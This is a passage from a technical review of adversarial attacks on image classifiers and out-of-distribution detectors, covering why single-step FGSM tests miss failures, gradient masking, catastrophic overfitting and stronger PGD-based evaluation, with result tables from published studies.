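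Even the FGSM results are poor in practical terms. At a threshold that accepts 95% of unmodified images, the best detector on the ImageNet ResNet-50 accepts 71.7% of the FGSM images and the worst accepts 96.1%. On CIFAR-100, the best detector, ODIN, accepts 39.7%.

The table leaves out ImageNet-200 and Swin-T because the published results for them can't both be right. For every detector and attack, the values for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 match those for Swin-T on the full ImageNet to two decimal places. In both sets, the FGSM results also equal the DeepFool results. There must be a copying error, since different networks, datasets and attacks would not produce identical values. The listed accuracy of 95.99% for Swin-T is also suspicious, since the network normally gets about 81% on ImageNet, and 96% is closer to its top-five accuracy.

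The study therefore has no usable results for transformers. Gursoy and Mansard's 2026 comparison, which includes two transformers, suggests that this gap matters, because different detectors failed on different networks.

### Why PGD images can look more familiar than unmodified ones

FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 59.2% of images, and PGD fooled it on 99.9%. This difference in strength also affects the resulting logits. A step that increases the loss raises the logits of rival classes in proportion to their probabilities, and at the original image several rivals may have similarly small probabilities. Once one rival becomes more probable than the others, its logit receives most of the increase. PGD recomputes the gradient and keeps raising that logit, while FGSM stops after the first step.

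For example, an image might start with logits of 10, 4 and 3, where the first belongs to the correct class. FGSM could change them to 5.5, 6 and 4, giving a wrong class the highest softmax probability, but only 0.57. Several PGD steps could change them to 1, 15 and 4, giving that class a probability above 0.999. A softmax detector would probably flag the first attacked image and accept the second. Detectors based on the largest logit or the energy would accept the second even more readily, because its largest logit is 15, compared with 10 for the original image.

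DeepFool shows that how often an attack fools the classifier doesn't determine how easy its images are to detect. The next table compares all four attacks on two detectors.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: images fooled | CIFAR-10: softmax AUROC | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis AUROC | ImageNet ResNet-50: images fooled | ImageNet ResNet-50: softmax AUROC | ImageNet ResNet-50: Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
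| FGSM | 59.2% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 52.9% |
| PGD | 99.9% | 43.6% | 84.5% | 99.97% | 4.1% | 99.95% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 86.9% | 79.6% | 100% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| Masked PGD | 68.1% | 74.7% | 69.9% | 98.5% | 22.2% | 90.0% |

DeepFool fools the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image, but the softmax detector catches its images more easily than FGSM's. The attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the new class and the old one have almost equal probabilities, so the largest probability can't be much above 0.5. That is unusually low for CIFAR-10. The softmax detector does worse on ImageNet, probably because the classifier already splits its probability among similar classes for many ordinary photographs.

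Lorenz and colleagues also looked for traces of each attack in Grad-CAM heat maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. They compared the maps of the original and attacked images pixel by pixel and by overall structure. DeepFool clearly shifted many of the maps but left many others almost unchanged, so a detector that relied on these shifts would miss a good share of the DeepFool images.

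### Why the Mahalanobis detector reverses the pattern

PGD can make a classifier very confident by pushing features far outside their normal range, since nothing in the classification loss keeps them near a class mean. Softmax turns the extreme features into a high probability, but the Mahalanobis detector measures a large distance from every class. OpenMax exploits the same weakness when an attacker aims for a high logit and ignores the rest of the class's pattern. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's resistance to its use of the covariance. This fits the account above, because the detector gives heavy weight to changes along directions in which features normally vary little.

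That doesn't explain why FGSM images on ImageNet look normal to the same detector, but the results for the relative Mahalanobis detector may help explain it. This detector fits one more Gaussian to all the training images regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. On FGSM images from ImageNet, its AUROC is 73.3%, while the plain version is near chance at 52.9%. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 79.5% and 51.3%.

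The relative detector subtracts an image's squared distance to the overall distribution from its squared distance to the nearest class. If FGSM increases this difference but leaves the distance to the nearest class about the same, the distance to the overall distribution must usually have shrunk. For example, an unmodified image might have a distance of 40 to both, for a difference of 0. An FGSM image with distances of 40 to the class and 30 to the overall distribution would have a difference of 10, so only the relative detector would flag it. A PGD image with distances of 90 and 70 would be flagged by both the relative detector and one that uses only the distance to the nearest class.

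FGSM therefore seems to weaken the features that mark an image as a member of its class and move the image towards the average training image. The lower softmax scores of FGSM images are consistent with this. The explanation is an inference from the AUROC values, and measuring the two distances directly would be a simple check.

Lorenz and colleagues write that the two Mahalanobis detectors can partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD images on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but their results support a narrower claim. The plain detector catches PGD and masked PGD images but is near chance on FGSM. The relative detector catches PGD images, is moderately good on FGSM, and is near chance on masked PGD (51.0%). On DeepFool images, the plain detector is near chance (49.2%) and the relative one does somewhat better (65.1%).

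The plain detector's 79.2% on CIFAR-10 FGSM images is also far below the more than 99% that Lee and colleagues reported. The two tests probably used different versions of the method. OpenOOD has a version that combines several layers and a basic version that uses only the last feature layer and does not fit weights on attacked images. If the comparison used the basic version, much of the earlier detector's success on FGSM came from the additional layers and from fitting the weights to FGSM images.

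### Images that failed to fool the classifier

When an attack fails, the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. It matters whether the tester counts such images, because on CIFAR-10 about 41% of the FGSM images did not fool the classifier, compared with 0.1% of the PGD images. Lorenz and colleagues report that they attacked the test sets and then evaluated the detectors, but they do not say whether they removed the failed images first.

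The published numbers don't settle the matter, but they do rule out one possibility. Suppose the failed images were included and scored exactly like unmodified images. They would contribute an AUROC of 50%, and even perfect detection of the successful ones would give at most

0.592 × 100% + 0.408 × 50% = 79.6%

Nine of the sixteen detectors exceed this limit on CIFAR-10, including the softmax detector at 81.1%. Either the study excluded images on which the attack failed, or FGSM also lowered the scores of those images. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a step that raises the loss usually lowers the correct class's probability even if that class remains the top prediction. In that case, part of the detector's apparent success comes from flagging images that the classifier still gets right.

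A more useful result is the share of all attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. We can bound this share from the published rates, assuming both cover all attacked images. If the CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 59.2% of FGSM images and the softmax detector accepts 67.2%, then between 26.4% and 59.2% of the images are both mislabeled and accepted. For PGD, the detector accepts 99.3% of images, and at least 99.2% are both mislabeled and accepted.

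By the same calculation, FGSM is the more damaging attack against the plain Mahalanobis detector on the ImageNet ResNet-50. FGSM fools the classifier on 93.3% of images and the detector accepts 90.6% of all attacked images, so at least 83.9% are both mislabelled and accepted. Under PGD, the detector accepts only 0.05%. If the study excluded the FGSM images that failed to fool the classifier, the share both mislabelled and accepted under FGSM is 0.933 × 0.906, or about 84.5%, so FGSM is more damaging either way.

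### The four-level roadmap and the advice against FGSM

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use while these well-known attacks defeat them. They propose four levels of testing for turning a detector into a defence:

1. Use strong attacks, and avoid settings that weaken them. FGSM is not recommended, because its single step makes it less effective than PGD.
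2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They suggest the full ImageNet, whose resolution and objects are closer to real applications.
3. Work out how the system would counter an attack. Attackers have often broken new defences quickly, for instance by approximating gradients that a defence hides or distorts.
4. Try to make the method fail with adaptive attacks designed against it, or with unknown images altered to look known.

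The roadmap doesn't require a detector to pass every level. It encourages new studies to complete at least the first, even when a detector has a different purpose, and is meant to show how far the detector's robustness has been tested. Under this approach, a defence must resist adaptive attacks, but that need not be the main goal of every outlier detector. This is reasonable for a detector meant to catch inputs that are unfamiliar but not adversarial, such as photographs from a new camera. It is harder to accept for a system that faces attackers, because they have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks in the first level.

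The advice against FGSM is sound if it means not relying on FGSM alone. For fourteen of the sixteen detectors, a test with only FGSM would have greatly overstated their robustness. But a tester who used only PGD would have given the plain Mahalanobis detector an almost perfect score on ImageNet and missed that it accepts nine in ten FGSM images. An attack that is stronger against the classifier isn't always stronger against the detector. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so there is little reason to leave it out of a set of attacks.

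### Robust detection and robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that detecting adversarial images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection may sound easier because the system only has to flag that something is wrong. A system that can reject inputs is robust at distance ε on an image x with label y if it accepts x and labels it y, and if it either rejects or labels as y each image within ε of x. From such a system, one can build a classifier without a reject option that is robust at distance ε/2.

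Given an input x̂, this classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the original system accepts, and returns that image's label. Suppose an attacker produces x̂ by changing a protected image x by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. The original system must have labelled that image y, so the new classifier is correct.

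The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If x̂ is within ε of x, the image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. The detector therefore rejects x̂ whenever the classifier gets it wrong.

Neither construction is practical, because nobody can search every image in the permitted range, but the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detection result implies a classifier far more robust than any researchers have built, the detector's test was probably too weak. Tramèr applied this check to published detectors and found that most of the claims he examined implied such a classifier.

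On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector accepts 0.05% of PGD images but 90.6% of FGSM images at the same threshold and budget of 4/255, so PGD is not the worst possible attack. If it were, at least 71% of images would be protected at that distance, because the ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.8% of unmodified images and a threshold set in the usual way refuses another 5% at most. One could then turn an ordinary ResNet-50, which PGD fools on 99.97% of images, into a classifier with at least 71% accuracy under every attack up to 2/255, without any adversarial training.

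## Why one gradient step can miss a failure

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance ε in that direction, so it can miss a harmful image that lies well within ε. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead to harmful images that exist nearby. It can result from a detector's design, such as a rounding step, or from training, especially training on the same one-step attack later used to test the network.

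### Curvature and overshooting

Suppose the familiarity score of an unknown image varies along the gradient direction as

s(δ) = 0.2 + 0.4·sin(πδ/ε)

where δ is the change to each pixel, and the detector accepts the image if the score is at least 0.5. The slope at the start is 0.4π/ε, so FGSM's linear approximation predicts a score of about 1.46 after a full step. In fact the score rises, falls again and is back at 0.2 when δ reaches ε. The detector refuses the image, and the tester records a pass.

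| Change to each pixel | 0 | ε/4 | ε/2 | 3ε/4 | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Decision | refuse | refuse | accept | refuse | refuse |

An iterative attack with steps of ε/4 reaches 0.6 on its second step, and the detector accepts the image. The slope is zero at this peak, so the attack stays there.

Trying several step sizes in FGSM could also have exposed the failure. A change of ε/2 is within the budget, so a success at ε/2 counts as a failure of the detector at budget ε. The extra tests take little compute because they reuse the same gradient, and each new step size requires only one more run of the detector. In this example, any step between 0.27ε and 0.73ε exposes the failure, so adding ε/2 to a test that tried only ε/4 and ε would be enough to find it.

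Similar curves appear in real networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the classification loss along the gradient direction for several CIFAR-10 networks. In those with masked gradients, the loss rose sharply near the image and then fell rapidly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) found that the average loss rises steadily with the size of the FGSM step in networks trained on PGD images, but not in those trained on FGSM images.

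A single step can overshoot slightly on ordinary networks too. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The undefended network's accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubled from eight brightness levels to sixteen.

Varying the step size only searches along one straight line, so it can't help if the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction.

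### Softmax outputs that round to 1

When the network is very confident, the gradient of a detector based on the largest softmax probability can round to zero. With two classes, the probability of the leading class flattens as the gap between the logits grows, and its gradient shrinks exponentially. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken it, but a gradient rounded to zero has no sign and gives FGSM no direction to step in.

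In 32-bit arithmetic, the leading class's probability p rounds to exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 above the other, and the computed derivative for the leading logit becomes zero. The other logit's derivative stays nonzero at larger gaps because computers store numbers near 0 more finely than numbers near 1. At a gap of about 100, it rounds to zero too, and FGSM returns the original image unchanged. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two derivatives become zero at gaps of about 8 and 17.

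The tester can avoid saturation by differentiating the gap between the logits instead of the probability. With two classes, both objectives give the same gradient signs in exact arithmetic. The largest logit and the energy score don't saturate either.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, suggests that training can create regions where the loss is nearly flat. If the network's last layer increases the correct class's lead without changing any prediction, the gradient of the classification loss shrinks exponentially. Attacks with few steps then stall, but longer attacks still find the decision boundary. Pan presents this as a sketch and does not prove that it happens in large networks.

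### Thresholds, filters, lookups and random noise

A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer. A tiny change to the image almost never changes that answer, so the answer's derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The tester therefore has to differentiate the score before the threshold is applied.

Input filters can cause the same problem. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel to the nearest eighth. A pixel at 0.30 becomes 0.25, and a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. But if an attacker raises the pixel by 0.02, the filter outputs 0.375, a change more than six times as large as the attacker's. An attack that takes one step based on the gradient would miss this weakness. A common workaround is to run the filter normally but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged.

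Nearest-neighbour detectors compare an image's features with those of stored training images. The distance to any one stored image has a usable gradient, but the search for the nearest one often runs in separate software that backpropagation can't reach. Even if the tester works around this, the gradient reflects only the current nearest image, and a full step may bring the features close to a different one.

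Random noise makes the gradient's signs unreliable. If the true slope for a pixel is 0.1 and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, one gradient has the correct sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 independent gradients reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time, but the attack then takes about 100 times as much computation per image.

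### A maximum whose leading class changes

The gradient of the largest logit depends only on the class that leads at the original image, so a single step can leave another class above the threshold. Suppose a false novelty attack starts from a known image with logits of 10 and 9, the detector accepts images whose largest logit is above 8, and the attacker can lower the two logits by a total of 4. One step lowers the first logit to 6 but leaves the second at 9, so the detector still accepts the image. An iterative attack switches to the second logit as soon as it becomes the largest and can bring both down to 7.5, so the detector rejects the image.

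In a false familiarity attack, an unknown image might have logits of 4.0 for "dog" and 3.8 for "cat", with a threshold of 6 on the largest logit. If the full budget could raise "dog" by 1 or "cat" by 3, FGSM would raise "dog" to 5 and fail. Raising "cat" to 6.8 would have succeeded. PGD from the original image could fail too, because "dog" remains the largest logit at every step. The tester would have to start from random points or attack each class separately. Detectors that measure the distance to the nearest class mean have the same weakness, because the nearest class can change along the path.

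### Label leaking

Label leaking can make a network classify attacked images more accurately than unmodified ones, and it may have inflated Shao and colleagues' FGSM results. Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when they trained Inception v3 on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. They trained one network with FGSM and another with a step towards the least likely class, then tested each with the attack used in its training.

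| Attack in training and testing | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack that raises accuracy by 12 points is not measuring robustness. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the rise to the label-dependent pattern that FGSM leaves in an image. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not use the true label.

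The recommendation to test with the network's predicted label instead of the true one is sensible, but it may not always be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy without true labels and argues that it results naturally from one-step training. At some small budgets, the step lowered the loss instead of raising it.

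A similar leak could affect a detector trained on attacked images from both groups. The direction of an informed attack reveals which group an image belongs to, so the detector could learn to recognise this direction without becoming robust. Using an uninformed attack on every image would remove the clue.

### Gradient masking after one-step training

A network can resist one-step attacks without label leaking and still have almost no resistance to iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks towards the least likely class. It correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images when each pixel could change by up to sixteen levels. An iterative attack towards the least likely class reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

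*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how training can cause a one-step attack to miss a failure. Training on one-step attacks rewards a low loss at the point the attack reaches. A network can achieve this with a low loss everywhere within the perturbation budget, or with a loss that curves so sharply near the image that the attack reaches a harmless point. The attack depends on the network's own gradient, so training can weaken the attack without making the network more robust.

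The sine example follows the same pattern. Its score is low at δ = 0 and δ = ε, the two points where training on unmodified and FGSM images would evaluate it, but that training does not constrain the peak between them.

Tramèr and colleagues found that one gradient step produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on a version trained on one-step attacks. The second network's gradients pointed in poor directions for increasing the loss. They were larger on average than the ordinary network's, which rules out a flat loss as the cause.

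To escape the sharp curvature near the image, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α·sign(r)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

Here r is a list of random numbers centred on zero, and α was half of ε. The table gives the networks' error rates with changes limited to sixteen levels. All the direct attacks aimed at the least likely class, so for them the second formula uses the loss for that class and the opposite sign.

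| Attack | Gradients | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Strongest attack transferred from other networks | – | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The ordinary one-step attack raises the trained network's error rate by less than five points, but a random step followed by one gradient step raises it by almost 43, which is also more than two gradient steps do. So for this network, the gradient at the original image is a worse guide than a random direction.

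A random start adds little computation to a one-step test, but a network can be trained to resist that attack as well. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images from the randomised version of FGSM. The network classified more than 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a network can suddenly lose its robustness during one-step training, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Its accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, even on the training images, but it still withstands the FGSM attack used in training.

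They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and varied the starting point and step size. After each step, they reduced any pixel change larger than the budget to 8/255. They tested the networks with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The average pixel changes in the table are calculated from the attack's formula and ignore the limits on valid pixel values.

| Start | Step size | Average change per pixel | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
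|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | ε | ε | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | ε | 0.75ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 1.25ε | 0.86ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 2ε | ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Accuracy on unmodified images does not reveal the collapse. The two networks with no robustness are about as accurate as the others.

Wong and colleagues suggested that training images need to cover the whole permitted range. In both failed runs, the attack moved nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network was not trained on smaller changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of a random start to a smaller average change, which keeps the attack where the linear approximation is better. The table fits both explanations, because the failed runs also had the largest average changes.

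Results at larger budgets favour the second explanation. At ε = 16/255, the random start still covers the whole range, but training with a random start gave only 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training on PGD images. In longer training, a random start can delay the collapse without preventing it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a delay from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

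*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the ability to recover from a collapse matters more than the random start. Its experiment used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches of images whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust. Training with a random start and no PGD collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

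Pan recorded the collapse of a CIFAR-10 network by saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer pointed toward the images that fooled the network.

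Even a short iterative attack missed this collapse. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack revealed the failure. Pan also moved gradually from a robust set of weights to a collapsed one. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by 69–77%, so a designer watching only the loss would see almost no sign of the collapse.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its input. On this view, the FGSM pattern acts as the trigger. This resembles label leaking, in which the network also recognises the attack instead of resisting it.

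### Preventing the collapse

The remedy that takes the least compute is to run PGD on a few training images and stop training when accuracy on them falls sharply. In Wong and colleagues' experiments with this early stopping, the network trained on attacks that started from the original image had 38.86% accuracy under PGD. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 71.14% instead of 85.18%, because training ended early.

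Other methods change the attack. *SORA* (2026) groups many of them into those that add randomness and those that adapt the step size. Some add more noise than Wong and colleagues did and no longer return the image to the permitted range, while others choose a step size for each image. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) uses two attack steps, gradually increases the budget during training and averages the network's weights over time.

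Tramèr and colleagues instead added training images attacked through other, fixed networks. Training cannot weaken those attacks by changing the gradient of the network being trained. For Inception v3, this method reduced the error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%. But under direct attacks with a random start or several steps, error rates stayed similar to those after ordinary one-step training.

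A third approach adds a penalty to the training loss. One of Vivek and Babu's penalties discourages the network from giving different logits to the FGSM and iterative versions of the same image, since a growing difference is an early sign of masking. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) penalises "abnormal" adversarial images, whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it. A few of these images appear before the collapse. Detector testers could check for a similar warning sign by counting the unknown images whose familiarity score falls after a step meant to raise it.

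Pan keeps a running average of the weights and restores it when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight percentage points. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 37.28% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% |
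| Pan's one-step method with weight resets | 50.45% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% |

One-step training can come very close to PGD training on this benchmark. The 37.28% figure is well above zero because the benchmark selects each run's best saved version, which works like early stopping. Pan's method did not collapse in any of four runs, but so few runs can't rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a separate run of the underlying training method, the network kept a high validation score under PGD but lost its robustness on the test set, so monitoring the validation score doesn't catch every collapse.

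All these experiments measure classification under attack, so they don't establish that the remedies protect a rejection component.

### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described several signs of gradient masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and Gomes lists three of them. Lamb, Binas and colleagues give similar checks, with reasons, in *Fortified Networks* (2018). Wong and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' 2019 work on evaluating adversarial robustness for best practice.

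- **Iterative attacks should do at least as well as one step.** Both attacks search the same range, and the FGSM image lies within it. If FGSM does better, the iterative attack has probably become stuck or has unsuitable settings.
- **Success should approach 100% as the budget grows.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, which leaves a classifier nothing to recognise. For a false familiarity attack, the attacker could turn the unknown image into a known one that the detector accepts.
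- **A larger budget should never make the best attack weaker.** Every image permitted by the smaller budget is also permitted by the larger one.
- **Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks.** An attacker with full access can do everything that one with less access can. If the black-box attack wins, the white-box attack is not making good use of its information.

The second check needs an iterative attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier's error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Tested with FGSM alone, that classifier would have seemed to fail the check even though no defence was masking its gradients.

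Gomes applied the checks to CIFAR-10 networks, and the table gives their accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The black-box attack, SPSA, estimates a direction from the network's outputs. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published training methods.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, not collapsed | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 26.0% |
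| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

A single comparison with PGD is enough to expose the masking in the collapsed network. Masking is harder to detect in Feature Scatter. PGD beats FGSM, and PGD without a limit brings accuracy to 0%, as expected. The black-box attack beats PGD by only half a percentage point, which may be a single image, since all the figures are multiples of 0.5% and the sample is therefore probably about 200 images. Yet AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 39.0%. So a network may pass all the checks and still have masking, although failing one is good evidence of it.

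For detectors, the tester should run these checks on the familiarity score, separately for each direction of attack, because a detector might have reliable gradients for lowering the scores of known images but poor ones for raising the scores of unknown images. The black-box check can reveal a problem, as when transferred FGSM attacks did more damage than direct ones to Shao and colleagues' open-set networks.

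### FGSM as a quick screen

FGSM is still useful because it takes little compute. For 10,000 images, Wong and colleagues' PGD test needs five million gradients (500 per image), while FGSM needs 10,000 (one per image). FGSM also has fewer settings than PGD, so fewer choices could weaken the attack.

If an unknown image altered by FGSM stays within the budget, still shows the same object and gets past the detector, that is enough to prove the detector can fail. A tester can therefore reject a weak detector after one FGSM run and save PGD, a stronger attack, for those that pass. Trying several step sizes and a random start makes the FGSM test stronger and adds little computation.

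FGSM can give a rough ranking of defences when gradients are reliable. Gomes found that accuracies under FGSM and AutoAttack were correlated for networks without gradient masking. For nine published defences with no clear signs of masking, accuracy was 6 to 12.5 points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. For Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, the gaps were 32.5 and 37 points, so FGSM would have ranked these two above much more robust defences.

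FGSM is least informative as a screen when the model was trained on FGSM examples. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) uses FGSM as the main gradient-based test in a security audit of models that predict patient outcomes. The audit's "hardened" models were trained on FGSM images, and they withstand FGSM better than the undefended models. Given what happened to the image classifiers, that improvement is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. The audit also includes an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, which is useful because masked gradients do not affect it.

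## Iterative attacks aimed at the detector, and certified bounds

A detector that withstands FGSM still needs a harder test, such as PGD run against the familiarity score for many steps and from several starting points. Most detectors fail this test, including several whose designers had reported that they were robust. Even if a detector passes, an untried attack might succeed, and only a mathematical certificate can rule that out.

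### PGD on the familiarity score

The attack repeats the detector-aware step from earlier sections and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·d·sign(∇ₓs(xᵗ)))

As before, d is +1 for unknown images and −1 for known ones. The tester should keep the most damaging score across all steps and restarts, because the last step doesn't always produce it.

A detector with only two pixels shows why restarts matter. Suppose its familiarity score is

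s(x) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3·max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and an unknown image has x₁ = 0.52 and x₂ = 0.48, so its score is 0.04. The budget is 0.1 per pixel, and the detector accepts scores of 0.4 or more. The gradient says to raise x₁ and lower x₂, so FGSM reaches a score of 0.24 and the detector still refuses the image. PGD from the original image follows the same gradient and also ends at 0.24. But lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by the full budget gives a score of 0.48, which the detector accepts.

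A random starting point puts x₂ above x₁ about 32% of the time, and from there PGD reaches 0.48. One random start therefore misses the failure about 68% of the time, and ten random starts all miss it about 2% of the time.

This thoroughness is expensive. With the 1,000 steps and ten restarts that Mirzaei and colleagues used, the attack needs 10,000 gradients per image.

### Early attacks on detectors

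In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all of them. They also advised against relying on quick attacks such as FGSM to evaluate a detector.

For detectors built as a separate network, they merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class. If D(x) is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image, the extra class has the logit

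z_{K+1}(x) = (D(x) + 1)·maxₖ zₖ(x)

Suppose the classifier's logits are 6, 4 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra logit is 9 and the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra logit is 3 and it outputs the first class. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged classifier has to fool both networks, and the tester doesn't have to choose a weight λ to balance the two aims.

Those detectors were designed to find altered known images. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues found that outlier detectors were also not robust to small changes in unknown images. They also attacked classifiers defended against adversarial images. Attacks that started from unknown images reached their target class up to four times as often as attacks that started from known ones. A classifier's robustness on known images is therefore a poor guide to its robustness on unknown ones.

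### Attacking one group or both

By 2022, researchers had claimed that several methods could robustly detect unknown images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that the original tests used attacks that were too weak, changes that were too small, or an objective that ignored the detector. They retested these methods on CIFAR-10, using PGD to attack the detector's own score with a budget of 8/255, and averaged AUROC over eight sets of unknown images.

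| Detector | No attack | Known images lowered | Unknown images raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax score | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, softmax score | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
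| HAT, Mahalanobis distance | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

OpenGAN learns to separate known images from artificial outliers. ALOE trains on attacked known images as well as the attacked outliers that ATOM uses. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to preserve accuracy on unmodified images. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method.

An attack moves the vision transformers from among the best detectors to among the worst. When PGD changes both groups, every method except ATD ranks images worse than chance, although some have an AUROC above 0.5 when only one group changes. ALOE, for example, has an AUROC of 0.664 or 0.538 when one group is attacked but 0.287 when both are, so a paper that attacked only one group would have found that ALOE beats chance.

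On the vision transformers, attacks that make unknown images look known do more harm to the softmax score, while attacks that make known images look unknown do more harm to the Mahalanobis distance. This is probably because the softmax score rises as soon as one class becomes confident, whereas a low Mahalanobis distance requires the whole feature vector to be close to a class mean. Moving a known image away from its mean only requires a change in a direction where the features normally vary little. A tester who tried only one type of attack would rank the two scores differently depending on which type they chose.

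The two sources described earlier give conflicting results for ATOM, with 88.94% under an attack on unknown images and 24.4% under an attack on both groups. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured the 44.7% in the ATOM row with only unknown images attacked, at the same budget of 8/255. Which groups were attacked therefore can't explain the whole gap, and the strength of the attack or the choice of unknown images must also matter.

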